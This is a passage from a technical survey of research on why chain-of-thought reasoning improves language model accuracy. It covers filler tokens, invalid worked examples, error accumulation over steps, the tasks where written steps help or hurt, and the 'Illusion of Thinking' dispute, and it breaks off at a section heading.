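| Kimi-K2-Thinking | −12.8 | −1.7 | +11.1 | −14.5 |
| GPT-4o | +2.3 | +9.8 | +7.5 | +12.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.6 | +3.8 | +4.4 | +3.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +1.2 | +3.6 | +2.3 | +4.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | −2.4 | −1.5 | +1.0 | −3.9 |
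| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +0.4 | −1.7 | −2.1 | −1.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +9.1 | −3.1 | −12.2 | +6.0 |

Kimi-K2-Thinking got worse at both tasks but still has the second-highest filtering gain. DeepSeek-R1 has the lowest, although it improved on one task by more than it declined on the other. The average filtering gain is 4.5 points, but the average sum is 0.4. GPT-4o is the clearest case of better filtering. Several of the others are reasoning models, which probably write a trace even after a direct prompt, so their results may compare two kinds of trace.

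### A separate mechanism or a result of decomposition

Breaking a problem into steps reduces what each step has to take into account, so filtering might be just another description of decomposition. The two are closely linked in the parity experiments. With one hidden bit out of 30, the task is pure filtering, since the model only has to find the right bit and copy it. The trace is then just the answer, so training with traces is identical to training without them. With four hidden bits, there are 27,405 possible sets of positions, and traces help enormously. If all the bits count, there is only one possible set and nothing to filter out. Finding the hidden positions is hard because there are several relevant bits mixed with irrelevant ones, so the result can't be credited to filtering alone.

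Weston and Sukhbaatar's results on trivia questions show that filtering can help when there is little to break into steps. But their model got this benefit only by rewriting the prompt, and thinking step by step didn't provide it.

An experiment could separate the two by varying the number of steps s and the number of irrelevant sentences m independently. For each combination, it would measure

G(s, m) = accuracy with a trace − accuracy of a direct answer

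If traces filter out irrelevant content independently of decomposition, G(1, m), the gain from a trace on one-step problems, should grow with the amount of irrelevant content m, because a one-step problem leaves nothing to decompose. If filtering is a by-product of decomposition, G(1, m) should stay flat, and irrelevant content should increase the gain only on problems with several steps. The experiment would need blank padding of the same length as a control, and problems on which direct answers are neither nearly always right nor nearly always wrong. It should also include direct answers to prompts with the irrelevant sentences removed, to measure how much of a trace's gain perfect filtering could produce.

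*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) already provides suitable problems. They are word problems generated from graphs of quantities, so the number of steps and the number of distractors can be set separately. On five-step problems, the share of GPT-4.1's traces with every step correct fell from 26% with one distractor to 2% with fifteen. Distractors did more harm on longer problems, as one would expect if every step is another chance to pick up the wrong number. But all the prompts asked for written steps, so the paper lacks the direct answers needed to calculate G.

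## The view that the meaning of the steps matters little

According to the explanations so far, a trace helps because of its content. It records where the cups are, supplies a fact that links two others, or leaves out the age of the oven. But a trace also gives the model extra tokens to compute with, and it puts the answer in a format the model was trained on. If these side effects produce most of the gain, nonsense of the right length or style should work almost as well. Other sceptics hold that the real reasoning happens in the model's hidden states, the vectors inside the network, and that the text only reflects it.

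### Dots in place of steps

Filler tokens have no content relevant to the problem. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters to use a row of dots instead of a written solution. Their main task, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list give zero when one adds each digit separately and drops the carries. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in 0. A written solution can go through all the pairs:

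| Pair | Sum without carries | Third number needed | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01, 10 | 11 | 99 | no |
| 01, 73 | 74 | 36 | no |
| 01, 27 | 28 | 82 | no |
| 10, 73 | 83 | 27 | yes |
| 10, 27 | 37 | 73 | yes |
| 73, 27 | 90 | 10 | yes |

The lines don't depend on each other, so a network can compute them all at once. With a dot in place of each line, one layer can add a pair of numbers at each dot, the next layer can search for the third number, and the position that produces the answer only has to check whether the search succeeded at any dot.

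The model learned the task with or without dots when the list had six three-digit numbers. When the list had twelve, the model got 100% right with dots but only 66% without them, which is little better than guessing, even though the models without dots trained for five times as many steps. Pfau and colleagues also froze a trained network and retrained only its last attention layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots, so the dots held useful results.

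However, the models could use dots in place of meaningful steps only after training on meaningful steps. Half of their training examples contained the written pair sums. Models trained on dots alone stayed at about 71% with fourteen numbers, no better than without dots. Training on ordinary written solutions, in which later steps depend on the results of earlier ones, also failed to teach the models to use dots in eight of nine runs.

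### More width but no more depth

Dots can't do everything that written steps can. A written "56" carries a result back to the first layer, but a dot is the same token whatever the model has computed, so it carries no result back. The layers process all the dots in parallel, so the longest chain of dependent operations is no longer than it would be without them. A polynomial number of dots makes the circuit for a forward pass larger but no deeper, and the model stays within TC0.

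Within that limit, padding the input with filler lets a transformer do more work in parallel. A list of n numbers contains about n³/6 triples, while one layer of attention compares only about n² pairs of positions. With n³ filler tokens, each triple can have its own position. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) determine which problems padded transformers can solve. They study families of transformers in which one simple program builds the network for each input length, and they let the padding grow as any fixed power of n. Such transformers solve exactly the problems in AC0 if their numbers have a constant number of bits, and exactly those in TC0 if the number of bits grows with log n. Longer vectors or still more bits don't let them solve any more problems.

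Running the same layers repeatedly adds depth. With about log n repetitions, a padded transformer can solve everything that majority circuits of depth log n can, including the five-cups problem. With filler alone, it can't solve that problem for long enough series of shuffles, unless TC0 and NC1 turn out to be equal.

The theorems don't rule out that extra positions help with short chains of dependent steps. A large model has enough layers to do several calculations in a row, and the extra positions may help it carry them out.

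### Filler in large models

Pfau and colleagues note that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had gained nothing from filler in earlier tests. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that many newer models do gain. He gave models 907 mostly easy competition problems and made them answer immediately. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 45.2% right with the problem alone and 51.0% when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed it. Dots and placeholder Latin worked about as well, and so did stating the problem five times.

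A reader of the post suggested that the longer prompt might signal that a correct answer was expected. Greenblatt then told the model to expect filler tokens but left them out, and it scored 45.8%. When he included the filler without explaining it, the model scored 50.4%, so the gain came from the tokens and not from the wording.

Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied what happens at the filler positions in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task was to add a number to a recalled fact, such as 93 to the age at which Mozart died. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on this task from 54% to about 72%. On short systems of equations, where each value depends on the one before, accuracy rose from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. Numbers or letters in scrambled order helped less as filler, and filler placed before the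 question didn't help at all.

Brauer and colleagues read the hidden states by converting the vectors at each layer into tokens, which the network normally does only after its last layer. When the question asked for the sum of two numerical facts, the first number appeared at the early filler positions, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the answer was wrong, both numbers still appeared but the sum was missing.

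They also tested whether the answer depends on these values. They took pairs of problems that added the same number to different facts, and copied what the network had stored at the filler positions from the first problem into the second. The first problem's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of tokens, and the model gave it as its answer 13% of the time.

In a written solution to the equations, each value appeared in the hidden states just before the model wrote it. With dots, the values instead appeared across the layers in the same order as in a direct answer, but over many positions. Brauer and colleagues say this looks like an ordinary single pass spread out, as the padding theorems would suggest, but they stress that this is a visual comparison on one task.

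The main problem for the sceptics is that filler helps much less than real reasoning. With up to 12,000 tokens of real reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of Greenblatt's problems, 45.4 percentage points more than without it. Filler added only 5.8 points, about an eighth as much. Its effect also varies across models. On generated arithmetic problems, 100 counting tokens raised Opus 4.5 from 46.8% to 58.7%, did nothing for GPT-5.1 and cut Gemini 3 Pro from 53.2% to 31.8%. Greenblatt adds that his results are consistent with filler helping only with arithmetic.

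Filler helps more on questions that need little reasoning. When Gekhman's group replaced traces on single-fact questions with "Let me think." repeated many times, most of the gain on single attempts remained. Extra computation may therefore explain much of a trace's benefit for recall, but only a small part of its benefit for mathematics.

### Wrong examples in the prompt

Another sceptical view is that worked examples show a model what a solution looks like, and that it hardly matters whether their reasoning is valid. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested this by rewriting the examples in a prompt with invalid reasoning. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The correct steps are 32 + 42 = 74 and 74 − 35 = 39. The invalid steps are 42 − 32 = 10, which is how many more chocolates the sister has,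 then 10 + 35 = 45 and 45 − 6 = 39, although the 6 appears nowhere in the problem.

| Examples in the prompt | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4% |
| Correct steps | 48.5% |
| Invalid steps | 39.5% |
| Correct steps with numbers and phrases out of order | 23.1% |
| Steps about other people and other numbers | 11.0% |

Wang and colleagues tested OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and say that invalid steps preserve over 80% of its performance, which is true of the raw scores. Invalid steps raise the score by 24 points over answers only, compared with 33 for valid steps. That is still a large share (73%) of the gain, even though the arithmetic in the invalid steps makes no sense.

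The model didn't imitate the invalid reasoning in the prompt. When its answer was correct, it had almost always reached it by valid steps. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly learned to reason before it saw the prompt, and that the examples led it to write steps that were in order and about the question. When the reasoning in the examples was off topic, 15 of the 20 traces they read were off topic too. The experiment shows that examples don't have to teach valid reasoning, but it can't show that the model's own steps could be just as wrong and still help.

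Invalid examples are also harmless only when the model already knows the task. In Hu and colleagues' city arithmetic task, where the model had to learn the rule from the examples, irrelevant steps greatly reduced GPT-4's accuracy. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes reasoning models that copied steps, and sometimes the conclusion, from an example that only shared some wording with the question.

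### Traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, put the nonsense into the training data, so the model learned to write it. They trained transformers of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The traces were logs of A*, a standard search algorithm that at each step explores the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance to the goal. In the "swapped" data, each maze came with its own correct path but the log from a different maze.

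After training on 500,000 loop-free mazes, a model that had seen only the paths solved 10.0% of new mazes. A model trained with correct logs solved 79.9%, and one trained with swapped logs solved 83.3%. The gap was larger on cave-like maps with loops, where the model trained with swapped logs solved 89.1% and the one trained with correct logs solved 56.2%. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy without making the logs matter more. On the loop-free mazes, the swapped-log model reached 99.5% even though it never wrote a valid log, while the correct-log model reached 89.6%. On the cave-like maps, the correct-log model's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that followed a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

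In a smaller data set, swapping a few of the correct logs lowered accuracy, but once the share of swapped logs passed a certain point, accuracy rose again until it matched or exceeded the original. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency matters more than correctness.

This is probably the sceptics' best evidence, though the logs may help partly by acting as filler. Search logs for these mazes often run to thousands of tokens, and a log from the wrong maze provides as many positions for hidden computation as one from the right maze. Training models with equally long rows of dots instead would test whether the form of a log adds anything beyond its length.

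The trace is also easy to do without in this task. All the mazes are the same size, so the search never becomes too large for the network, as a long series of shuffles does. And the answer is a sequence of moves, which the model writes one at a time and can read back. So even the swapped model writes meaningful intermediate results, though after the trace rather than in it.

Valmeekam and colleagues claim only that intermediate tokens can have a readable meaning but don't need one. When they trained Qwen3 8B, a pretrained language model, on the same kinds of data, they got largely similar results. But studying a network that has learned to work alongside irrelevant text doesn't show what a model does with the sensible text it normally trains on.

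### Unfamiliar combinations

If models mainly reproduce familiar patterns, their traces should break down on unfamiliar problems. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* using strings of letters and two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The researchers trained small models from scratch to apply two operations in a row and write the intermediate string.

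The models' output was exactly right 100% of the time on combinations of operations from training, but only 0.01% of the time on a new combination of the same two operations. On the new combination, they wrote the correct intermediate string and then a wrong answer. Models that had learned to change the letters and then move one kept to that order when the task reversed it. They always gave a wrong intermediate string and the right answer, because both orders produce the same result, such as turning APPLE into CCYRN.

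Zhao and colleagues support their view with a theorem that limits the error on new problems:

test error ≤ training error + 2B × (distance between the training and test problems) + a term that shrinks with more data

where B is the largest possible error on one problem. But this is only an upper limit. It guarantees low error on problems close to the training data and doesn't imply high error elsewhere. It also holds for models that write no steps.

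The experiments have a similar weakness as evidence about why steps help. Training on only three combinations of two operations does little to make a model learn the operations separately, while large language models are trained on an enormous variety of combinations. The models generally adapted quickly with a share of new examples as small as 0.015%, which suggests they had already learned most of what they needed. A model that fails on unfamiliar problems when it writes a trace might also fail without one.

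Familiarity matters in larger models. Pan and colleagues cite a 2024 study of toy-block planning problems, where chain of thought helped only when the examples in the prompt closely resembled the test problem. The learning account also predicts this, since a model can chain only the steps it has learned.

### Reasoning in the hidden states

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, distinguishes three possible sources of the benefit: the visible text, the hidden states, and the amount of serial computation. Most experiments change all three at once, because a prompt that asks for steps also adds forward passes and alters the hidden states in each one. Wang argues that researchers should treat the hidden states as the main object of study and the text as a partial interface to them.

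Much of Wang's argument draws on earlier work. Before a model writes out its reasoning, its hidden states already contain information about whether its answer will be correct. Strengthening a few internal features can raise accuracy even when the model isn't asked for steps. Models trained to reason in vectors instead of words can outperform models that write out their steps on tasks that require backtracking. Wang argues that more computation alone can't explain why particular hidden states have these effects.

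Wang also compared methods using the same amount of computation. On a revised version of GSM8K, methods that change hidden states did best, by 1.9 percentage points. On competition mathematics, extra sampling and search did best, by 3.4 points. On questions that require several documents, methods that work through the text did best, by 2.3 points, in a set-up that forced the answer to depend on a written plan. On programming, no type of method was clearly best.

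The title overstates these results. The margins are small, and what performs best varies by task. Wang presents the thesis only as a default working hypothesis, and says it would be in doubt if edits to the text repeatedly had stronger effects than matched changes to hidden states.

A more basic difficulty is that hidden states produce every token, so in one sense all of a model's reasoning is hidden, but that doesn't explain why Opus 4.5 goes from 45% to 91% when it can write. Wang answers that serial computation gives the hidden states more room to develop. Dots also give them room but help far less. They have no way to return a result to the first layer, since in an ordinary transformer only the choice of token can do that. Pan and colleagues describe attention heads that seem to use this route, attending to the tokens the model has just written and carrying the interim results forward.

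### Objections to the word "thoughts"

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, object to calling the text "thoughts". They say the word gives users false confidence in the answer and encourages them to read a long trace as a sign of effort. The maze experiments give some support to the second worry. On mazes like those in training, longer traces went with harder searches (a rank correlation of 0.98), but on unfamiliar maps there was almost no correlation (0.02).

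They accept that intermediate tokens improve performance, and they don't object to research on how they do so. They object to the belief that a user can read the trace as an account of how the model reached its solution. Their example is the "aha" in a trace from DeepSeek's R1 paper. A person who says "aha" has had a sudden change of mind, but the model's next pass differs from the previous one only in having one more token in its context.

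The "56" in the baker's problem is also only one more token, yet it lets the next pass divide 56 by 8. So the fact that an "aha" is only one more token doesn't prove that it does nothing. It may well do nothing, but only an experiment can show that.

As an alternative, Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that intermediate tokens work as additions to the prompt, which a person may or may not be able to read. For a task T, the model learns to produce an addition A such that

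P(model solves T, given T and A) > P(model solves T, given T alone)

They call this speculative, and the inequality mostly restates the puzzle without explaining why the added text that works so often consists of correct arithmetic. They propose that readable meaning may be a coincidence, because the training data happened to contain readable solutions. That could explain the style of a trace, but it is a less convincing explanation for the correct sums. When the prompt gave text-davinci-002 an example with invalid arithmetic about Leah's chocolates, the traces that led it to correct answers still contained valid steps.

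## Which tasks gain from written steps, and which lose

The explanations make different predictions about where written steps should help, so comparing gains across tasks is one way to choose between them.

| Account | Where the gain should be large | Where it should be small |
|---|---|---|
| Serial computation | Problems with many steps that depend on one another | Questions that one forward pass can settle |
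| Learning | New combinations of familiar steps | Questions that training text often answers directly |
| Usable information, through recall | Questions that need facts stored in the weights | Questions that state everything they need |
| Filtering | Cluttered prompts, even with only one step to take | Clean prompts |
| Extra tokens | Any task, if the trace is long enough | Nowhere in particular |

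The serial and learning accounts are hard to tell apart by looking at which tasks gain from written steps, because problems with many dependent steps are also ones that training text rarely answers without intermediate steps.

### Mathematics, logic and not much else

The usual baseline comes from *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, in which Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average score rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

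Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. Chain of thought raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems, but made little difference on most commonsense and reading questions. On the 13 datasets that tested knowledge, commonsense or informal reasoning, it helped significantly in 59 of the 182 combinations of model and dataset. Of those 59, 26 were on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, or its harder successor, MMLU Pro.

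Even on MMLU, the gain was mostly mathematical. Up to 95% of it came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. Including the output makes the equals sign less useful for predicting which questions will gain, because the sign then partly reflects whether the model did a calculation.

Sprague and colleagues also separated planning from execution. Suppose Courtney estimates a crowd at 48 people, and the estimate is 20% too high. The plan is to compute 48 ÷ 1.2, and executing it gives 40. The models first wrote the plan as a Python program. They then answered directly from the program, worked through it in writing, or passed it to a Python interpreter. For many models and datasets, the program alone accounted for only a minority of the gain. Working through it in writing helped much more, and the interpreter usually did best. The models could often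 work out what to calculate but needed the written steps to do the calculation.

Answer format complicates the comparison, because a GSM8K answer can be any number, while most commonsense datasets offer a few options. Under the power law in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, the error of a choice among N options is proportional to N^(2/d), where d measures how varied the inputs are, and the errors of successive choices add up. This implies that splitting one large choice into several small ones tends to lower the error, but splitting a small choice can raise it. For example, with d = 3, one choice among four options has a relative error of 2.5, while two yes-or-no choices have a total of 3.2.

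Some evidence suggests that answer format matters. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) compares switching thinking off with strict instructions to give only the answer. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions was near 85% either way, but on open-ended questions it was about 15 points lower under the strict instructions. But format can't explain the whole pattern. Sprague and colleagues found no overall gain from written steps on MuSiQue, even though it asks for short free-form answers that combine several facts. And a four-option algebra question still requires the model to find a number before it can choose an option.

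### Direct answers and the number of steps

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested Qwen-2.5-7B, Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B on five benchmarks. On most of them, direct answers were limited to 32 tokens, too few to write out a solution. Averaged over the models, chain of thought added 60.6 points on GSM8K and 60.5 on MATH, but only 3.2 on MMLU and 1.4 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

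For the largest model, accuracy (in percent) depended on the number of steps as follows. Kurtulush counted calculations for GSM8K and equations for MATH.

| Qwen-2.5-32B | 1 step | 2–3 steps | 4–6 steps | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, direct | 54.2 | 53.8 | 18.0 | 7.1 |
| GSM8K, with a trace | 97.9 | 94.8 | 91.5 | 92.9 |
| MATH, direct | 45.5 | 31.0 | 21.7 | 15.4 |
| MATH, with a trace | 88.3 | 88.4 | 85.1 | 82.7 |

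As GSM8K problems require more steps, direct accuracy falls steeply, while accuracy with a trace hardly changes. Only 14 of the problems had seven or more steps, but the trend is clear without them. Memorised answers don't explain the gap, because chain of thought still added 60 to 65 points when the problems had new names and numbers.

Kurtulush's second registered prediction was that written steps would lower accuracy on MMLU and ARC by adding noise to questions a model can answer in one pass. This was wrong, since none of the six comparisons showed a loss.

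The study has real limits. The models are small and nobody trained them to reason at length. Their direct answers on ARC were already 82% to 95% correct, possibly because the questions had appeared in their training data, so there was little left to gain. Kurtulush also assigned each benchmark a type of computation and had another model label the individual questions. Agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, against a target of 0.7. The labels matter less than they might seem to, because the table above doesn't depend on them. (The paper also assigns benchmarks to complexity classes, which is a stretch for GSM8K, since its problems stop at about eight steps.)

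Newer models trained to reason show gains on similar tasks. In *Scale or Reason?* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model trained on worked reasoning scored 55.4 on open-ended mathematics, while a 14-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary answers scored 53.7. *Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs* (2026) reports that thinking models beat their ordinary counterparts, often by a lot, on tasks that combine recall with tracking a changing state.

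### How errors build up

Each written step is also a chance to make a mistake. If every step is right with probability p, independently of the others, and the model never corrects itself, then

P(all n steps right) = pⁿ

At 99% per step, a model gets through 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time.

Under the same formula, small improvements in accuracy per step allow much longer tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses it to calculate the number of steps at which success falls to 50%, which is ln 0.5 ÷ ln p, where p is the accuracy per step. The result is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%.

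Neither assumption holds very well. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors concentrate in a few key tokens and that models often correct themselves, so accuracy should fall much more slowly than pⁿ. Correction does seem important. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that on the competition problems in MATH-500, thinking models recovered from 40.8% of detected failures and ordinary models from 17.8%.

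Mistakes can also cause further mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then had them keep a running total as new words arrived. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the conversation history, ordinary models made more errors later on, and larger size did not reduce the effect. Reasoning models were unaffected, but they still seem vulnerable to errors within a single trace. *FoE* (2026) finds that correcting the earliest error in a trace prevents many later ones, while correcting a later error leaves its source in place.

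Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, turn this into a theory. They treat a trace as a series of smaller questions. To compute 7 × 26, the model answers 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. It never needs to have seen a two-digit multiplication in training. The total error then has two parts:

error with steps ≤ error on the last question, if everything before it was right + error from reaching the wrong last question

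Written steps help because the last question the model has to answer can be much more familiar than the original one. But a mistake in an earlier step can make the final answer wrong. If a model working out 7 × 26 writes 7 × 6 = 43, it may add 43 to 140 correctly and still answer 183 instead of 182.

How fast that cost grows depends on a number r, which is the product of two sensitivities: how much an answer changes when its question changes, and how much the next question changes when the earlier text does. In the main case, a series of K questions multiplies the model's error on individual questions by a factor that grows like

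1 + r + r² + … + r^(K−2)

With 11 questions, this sum is about 2 if r is 0.5, exactly 10 if r is 1, and 1,023 if r is 2. Errors therefore stay bounded, grow linearly or grow exponentially. (If the answers dampen differences but the rule for forming questions enlarges them, growth can be exponential even with r below 1.)

The bound describes the worst case and holds only if small differences have limited effects. Zhang and colleagues prove that without this condition the final error can be as large as the scoring allows, even for a model that is almost right on every question. They also assume a fixed number of steps and no randomness. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026) derives three similar regimes for a simplified transformer, which depend on the lengths of the training traces and the context.

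Real traces can be too long as well as too short, and researchers disagree about why. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes that attention runs out of capacity, and contrasts this with the view that errors accumulate at a rate set by the difficulty of each step.

### Steps that repeat one rule

Written steps may also help more when they resemble one another. *When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (Wang, Dong and Lei, 2026) studies a model that has to work out the rules of a task from examples in its prompt. The paper treats a solution as a Markov chain, in which each state depends only on the previous state and the rule for that step. If all T steps follow the same rule, one worked example gives T observations of it, so the number of examples needed falls roughly in proportion to 1/T. If every step follows a different rule, each example gives only one observation per rule, and this reduction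 disappears.

Noise can increase the advantage of written steps. Suppose there are two possible states, and each step leads to the likelier one with probability 0.8. The likelier state then leads by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 after one step, but by only 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36 after two. The number of examples needed grows with 1 ÷ lead², so a model trained only on final answers needs about 2.8 times as many as one trained on single steps. Under other rules, the two-step lead is larger than the single-step lead, and direct answers are at less of a disadvantage or even do better.

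One test asked models for facts such as the third-largest city in the second-largest state. Chain of thought helped more when both rankings used the same criterion, population or area, than when one used population and the other used area. An explanation based on the similarity between steps also fits arithmetic, which repeats a few operations. But it covers only learning from examples in the prompt, so it can't explain why "Let's think step by step" helps when there are no examples.

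### Tasks on which deliberation lowers accuracy

Losses are less common than gains, but several studies report them.

| Task | Model | Without steps or thinking | With them | Same weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character-level tasks, one example in the prompt (*SyntaxBench* (2026)) | Qwen3.6-27B | 89.9% | 81.9% | yes |
| Short Python functions (Kurtulush) | Qwen-2.5-7B | 74.4% | 45.7% | yes |
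| Predicting students' most common wrong answer (*FoundationalASSIST* (2026)) | Qwen3-80B | 47.9% | 40.2% | no |
| Logic questions from LogiQA2 (*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*) | several | 58.4% | 54.1% | no |

The largest and least understood gain is in Python, where chain of thought raised Qwen-2.5-32B's accuracy by 23.2 points on the same benchmark. The direct condition also allowed 256 tokens, enough to write the function, so the comparison is between writing code straight away and explaining it first.

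Comparisons between differently trained models are weaker evidence than comparisons of the same model with thinking on and off. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), reasoning models had seemed worse than chat models at emotional support, but the researchers withdrew that claim after they switched thinking on and off within the same models and found no effect in eleven comparisons. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) likewise finds little evidence that thinking significantly lowers the accuracy of Qwen3 models on simple questions, although it makes them slower.

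Tasks that lose from written steps often reward a quick association more than a calculation. In *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026), thinking helped Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus plan in simulated environments but lowered their success at precise movements. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that extended thinking helps with questions about what a speaker means but hurts on some trick questions, perhaps because the model abandons a correct first answer. The length of the reasoning may cause some of the losses. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), long traces were associated with failure on questions about other people's beliefs, and limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the problem.

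### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known claim about the limits of written reasoning. It tested models on four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The paper compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek's R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, V3.

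On small puzzles, models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but on large ones the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter traces, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm didn't help.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the models' failures on the experiment's design. Some River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs of people can't cross under the rules in a boat that holds three. The longest Hanoi solutions didn't fit within the output limit, and models sometimes wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the 15-disk Hanoi puzzle, several models nearly always got it right,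 though he ran only a few trials.

The objection that some puzzles were impossible is correct, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves. Lawsen acknowledges that the output limit doesn't explain the Hanoi failures at eight or nine disks. He estimates that eight disks need only about 2,600 tokens. Having a model write a well-known program tests whether it knows the plan, not whether it can carry the plan out, which was the original task.

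In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four people, and struggled most with four or five pairs when the boat held only three. For the Tower of Hanoi, they removed the problem of output length by asking for only a few moves at a time, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks.

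A constant error rate would produce much of this apparent collapse. If a model solves the eight-disk puzzle (255 moves) half the time, the formula pⁿ implies an accuracy of 99.7% per move. The same accuracy gives 92% success with five disks and 6% with ten. But a constant error rate doesn't explain the shorter traces, or why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten.

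Later models can carry out far longer procedures. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues tested models on the running-total task, where the model receives the full plan. They found that R1 could complete more than 100 steps in one turn, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and GPT-5 over 2,100. GPT-5's total is about the number of steps needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 11 disks, although adding numbers is a different task. The collapse Apple's researchers observed looks more like a limit on how reliable particular models are than a fixed limit on written reasoning.

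### The best prediction and the missing comparison

The serial account predicts the pattern best, provided the limit is what a model has learned to do in one pass and not only its number of layers. Written steps help most on tasks with a lot to execute, and direct answers get worse as steps are added. The strict version, in which layers alone set the limit, fits less well, because a single pass can in principle add up a short list, yet DeepSeek-V3 couldn't keep a running total over even four steps when it answered directly. This favours combining the serial account with the learning account.

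Written steps raised scores by 60 points on GSM8K but by only 3 on MMLU, where the models' direct answers left at least 18 points to gain. Extra tokens alone can't easily explain that difference. Recall has a smaller role, mainly on the factual questions that Gekhman's group studied. Little evidence supports filtering as a separate source of gains.

Most of this evidence has a weak baseline, because nothing stopped the model from reasoning in its "direct" answer. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found this problem in 16 of 20 published comparisons in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*. They therefore compared a baseline in which they asked for the answer alone with one in which they wrote the opening of the answer themselves and cut the model off after 16 tokens.

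Whether researchers ask a model for a direct answer or force one can change which tasks appear to gain most from chain of thought. For Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off, chain of thought added 2.7 points on MATH-500 and 8.0 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks, compared with asking for a direct answer. Compared with forcing one, it added 16.0 and 16.2 points. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, the median gain across the open models was only 0.7 points.

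Nobody appears to have repeated Sprague and colleagues' broad survey with current flagship reasoning models forced to answer directly. Repeating it has become harder because three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off in their flagship models. A new survey would need to vary the number of steps, the missing facts, the clutter and the number of possible answers separately, since existing benchmarks change several of them at once.

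## How much reasoning models can do without writing it down

If written steps help because they supply serial depth, a model with more internal depth should need fewer of them. Testing this requires measuring how deep a network is between one readable token and the next, and how hard a problem it can solve without writing intermediate steps. Researchers began publishing estimates of both in 2025 and 2026. The main test case is now GPT-6 Astra, released by OpenAI in September 2026, which is far better than earlier models at answering without written reasoning.

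### Counting operations between readable tokens

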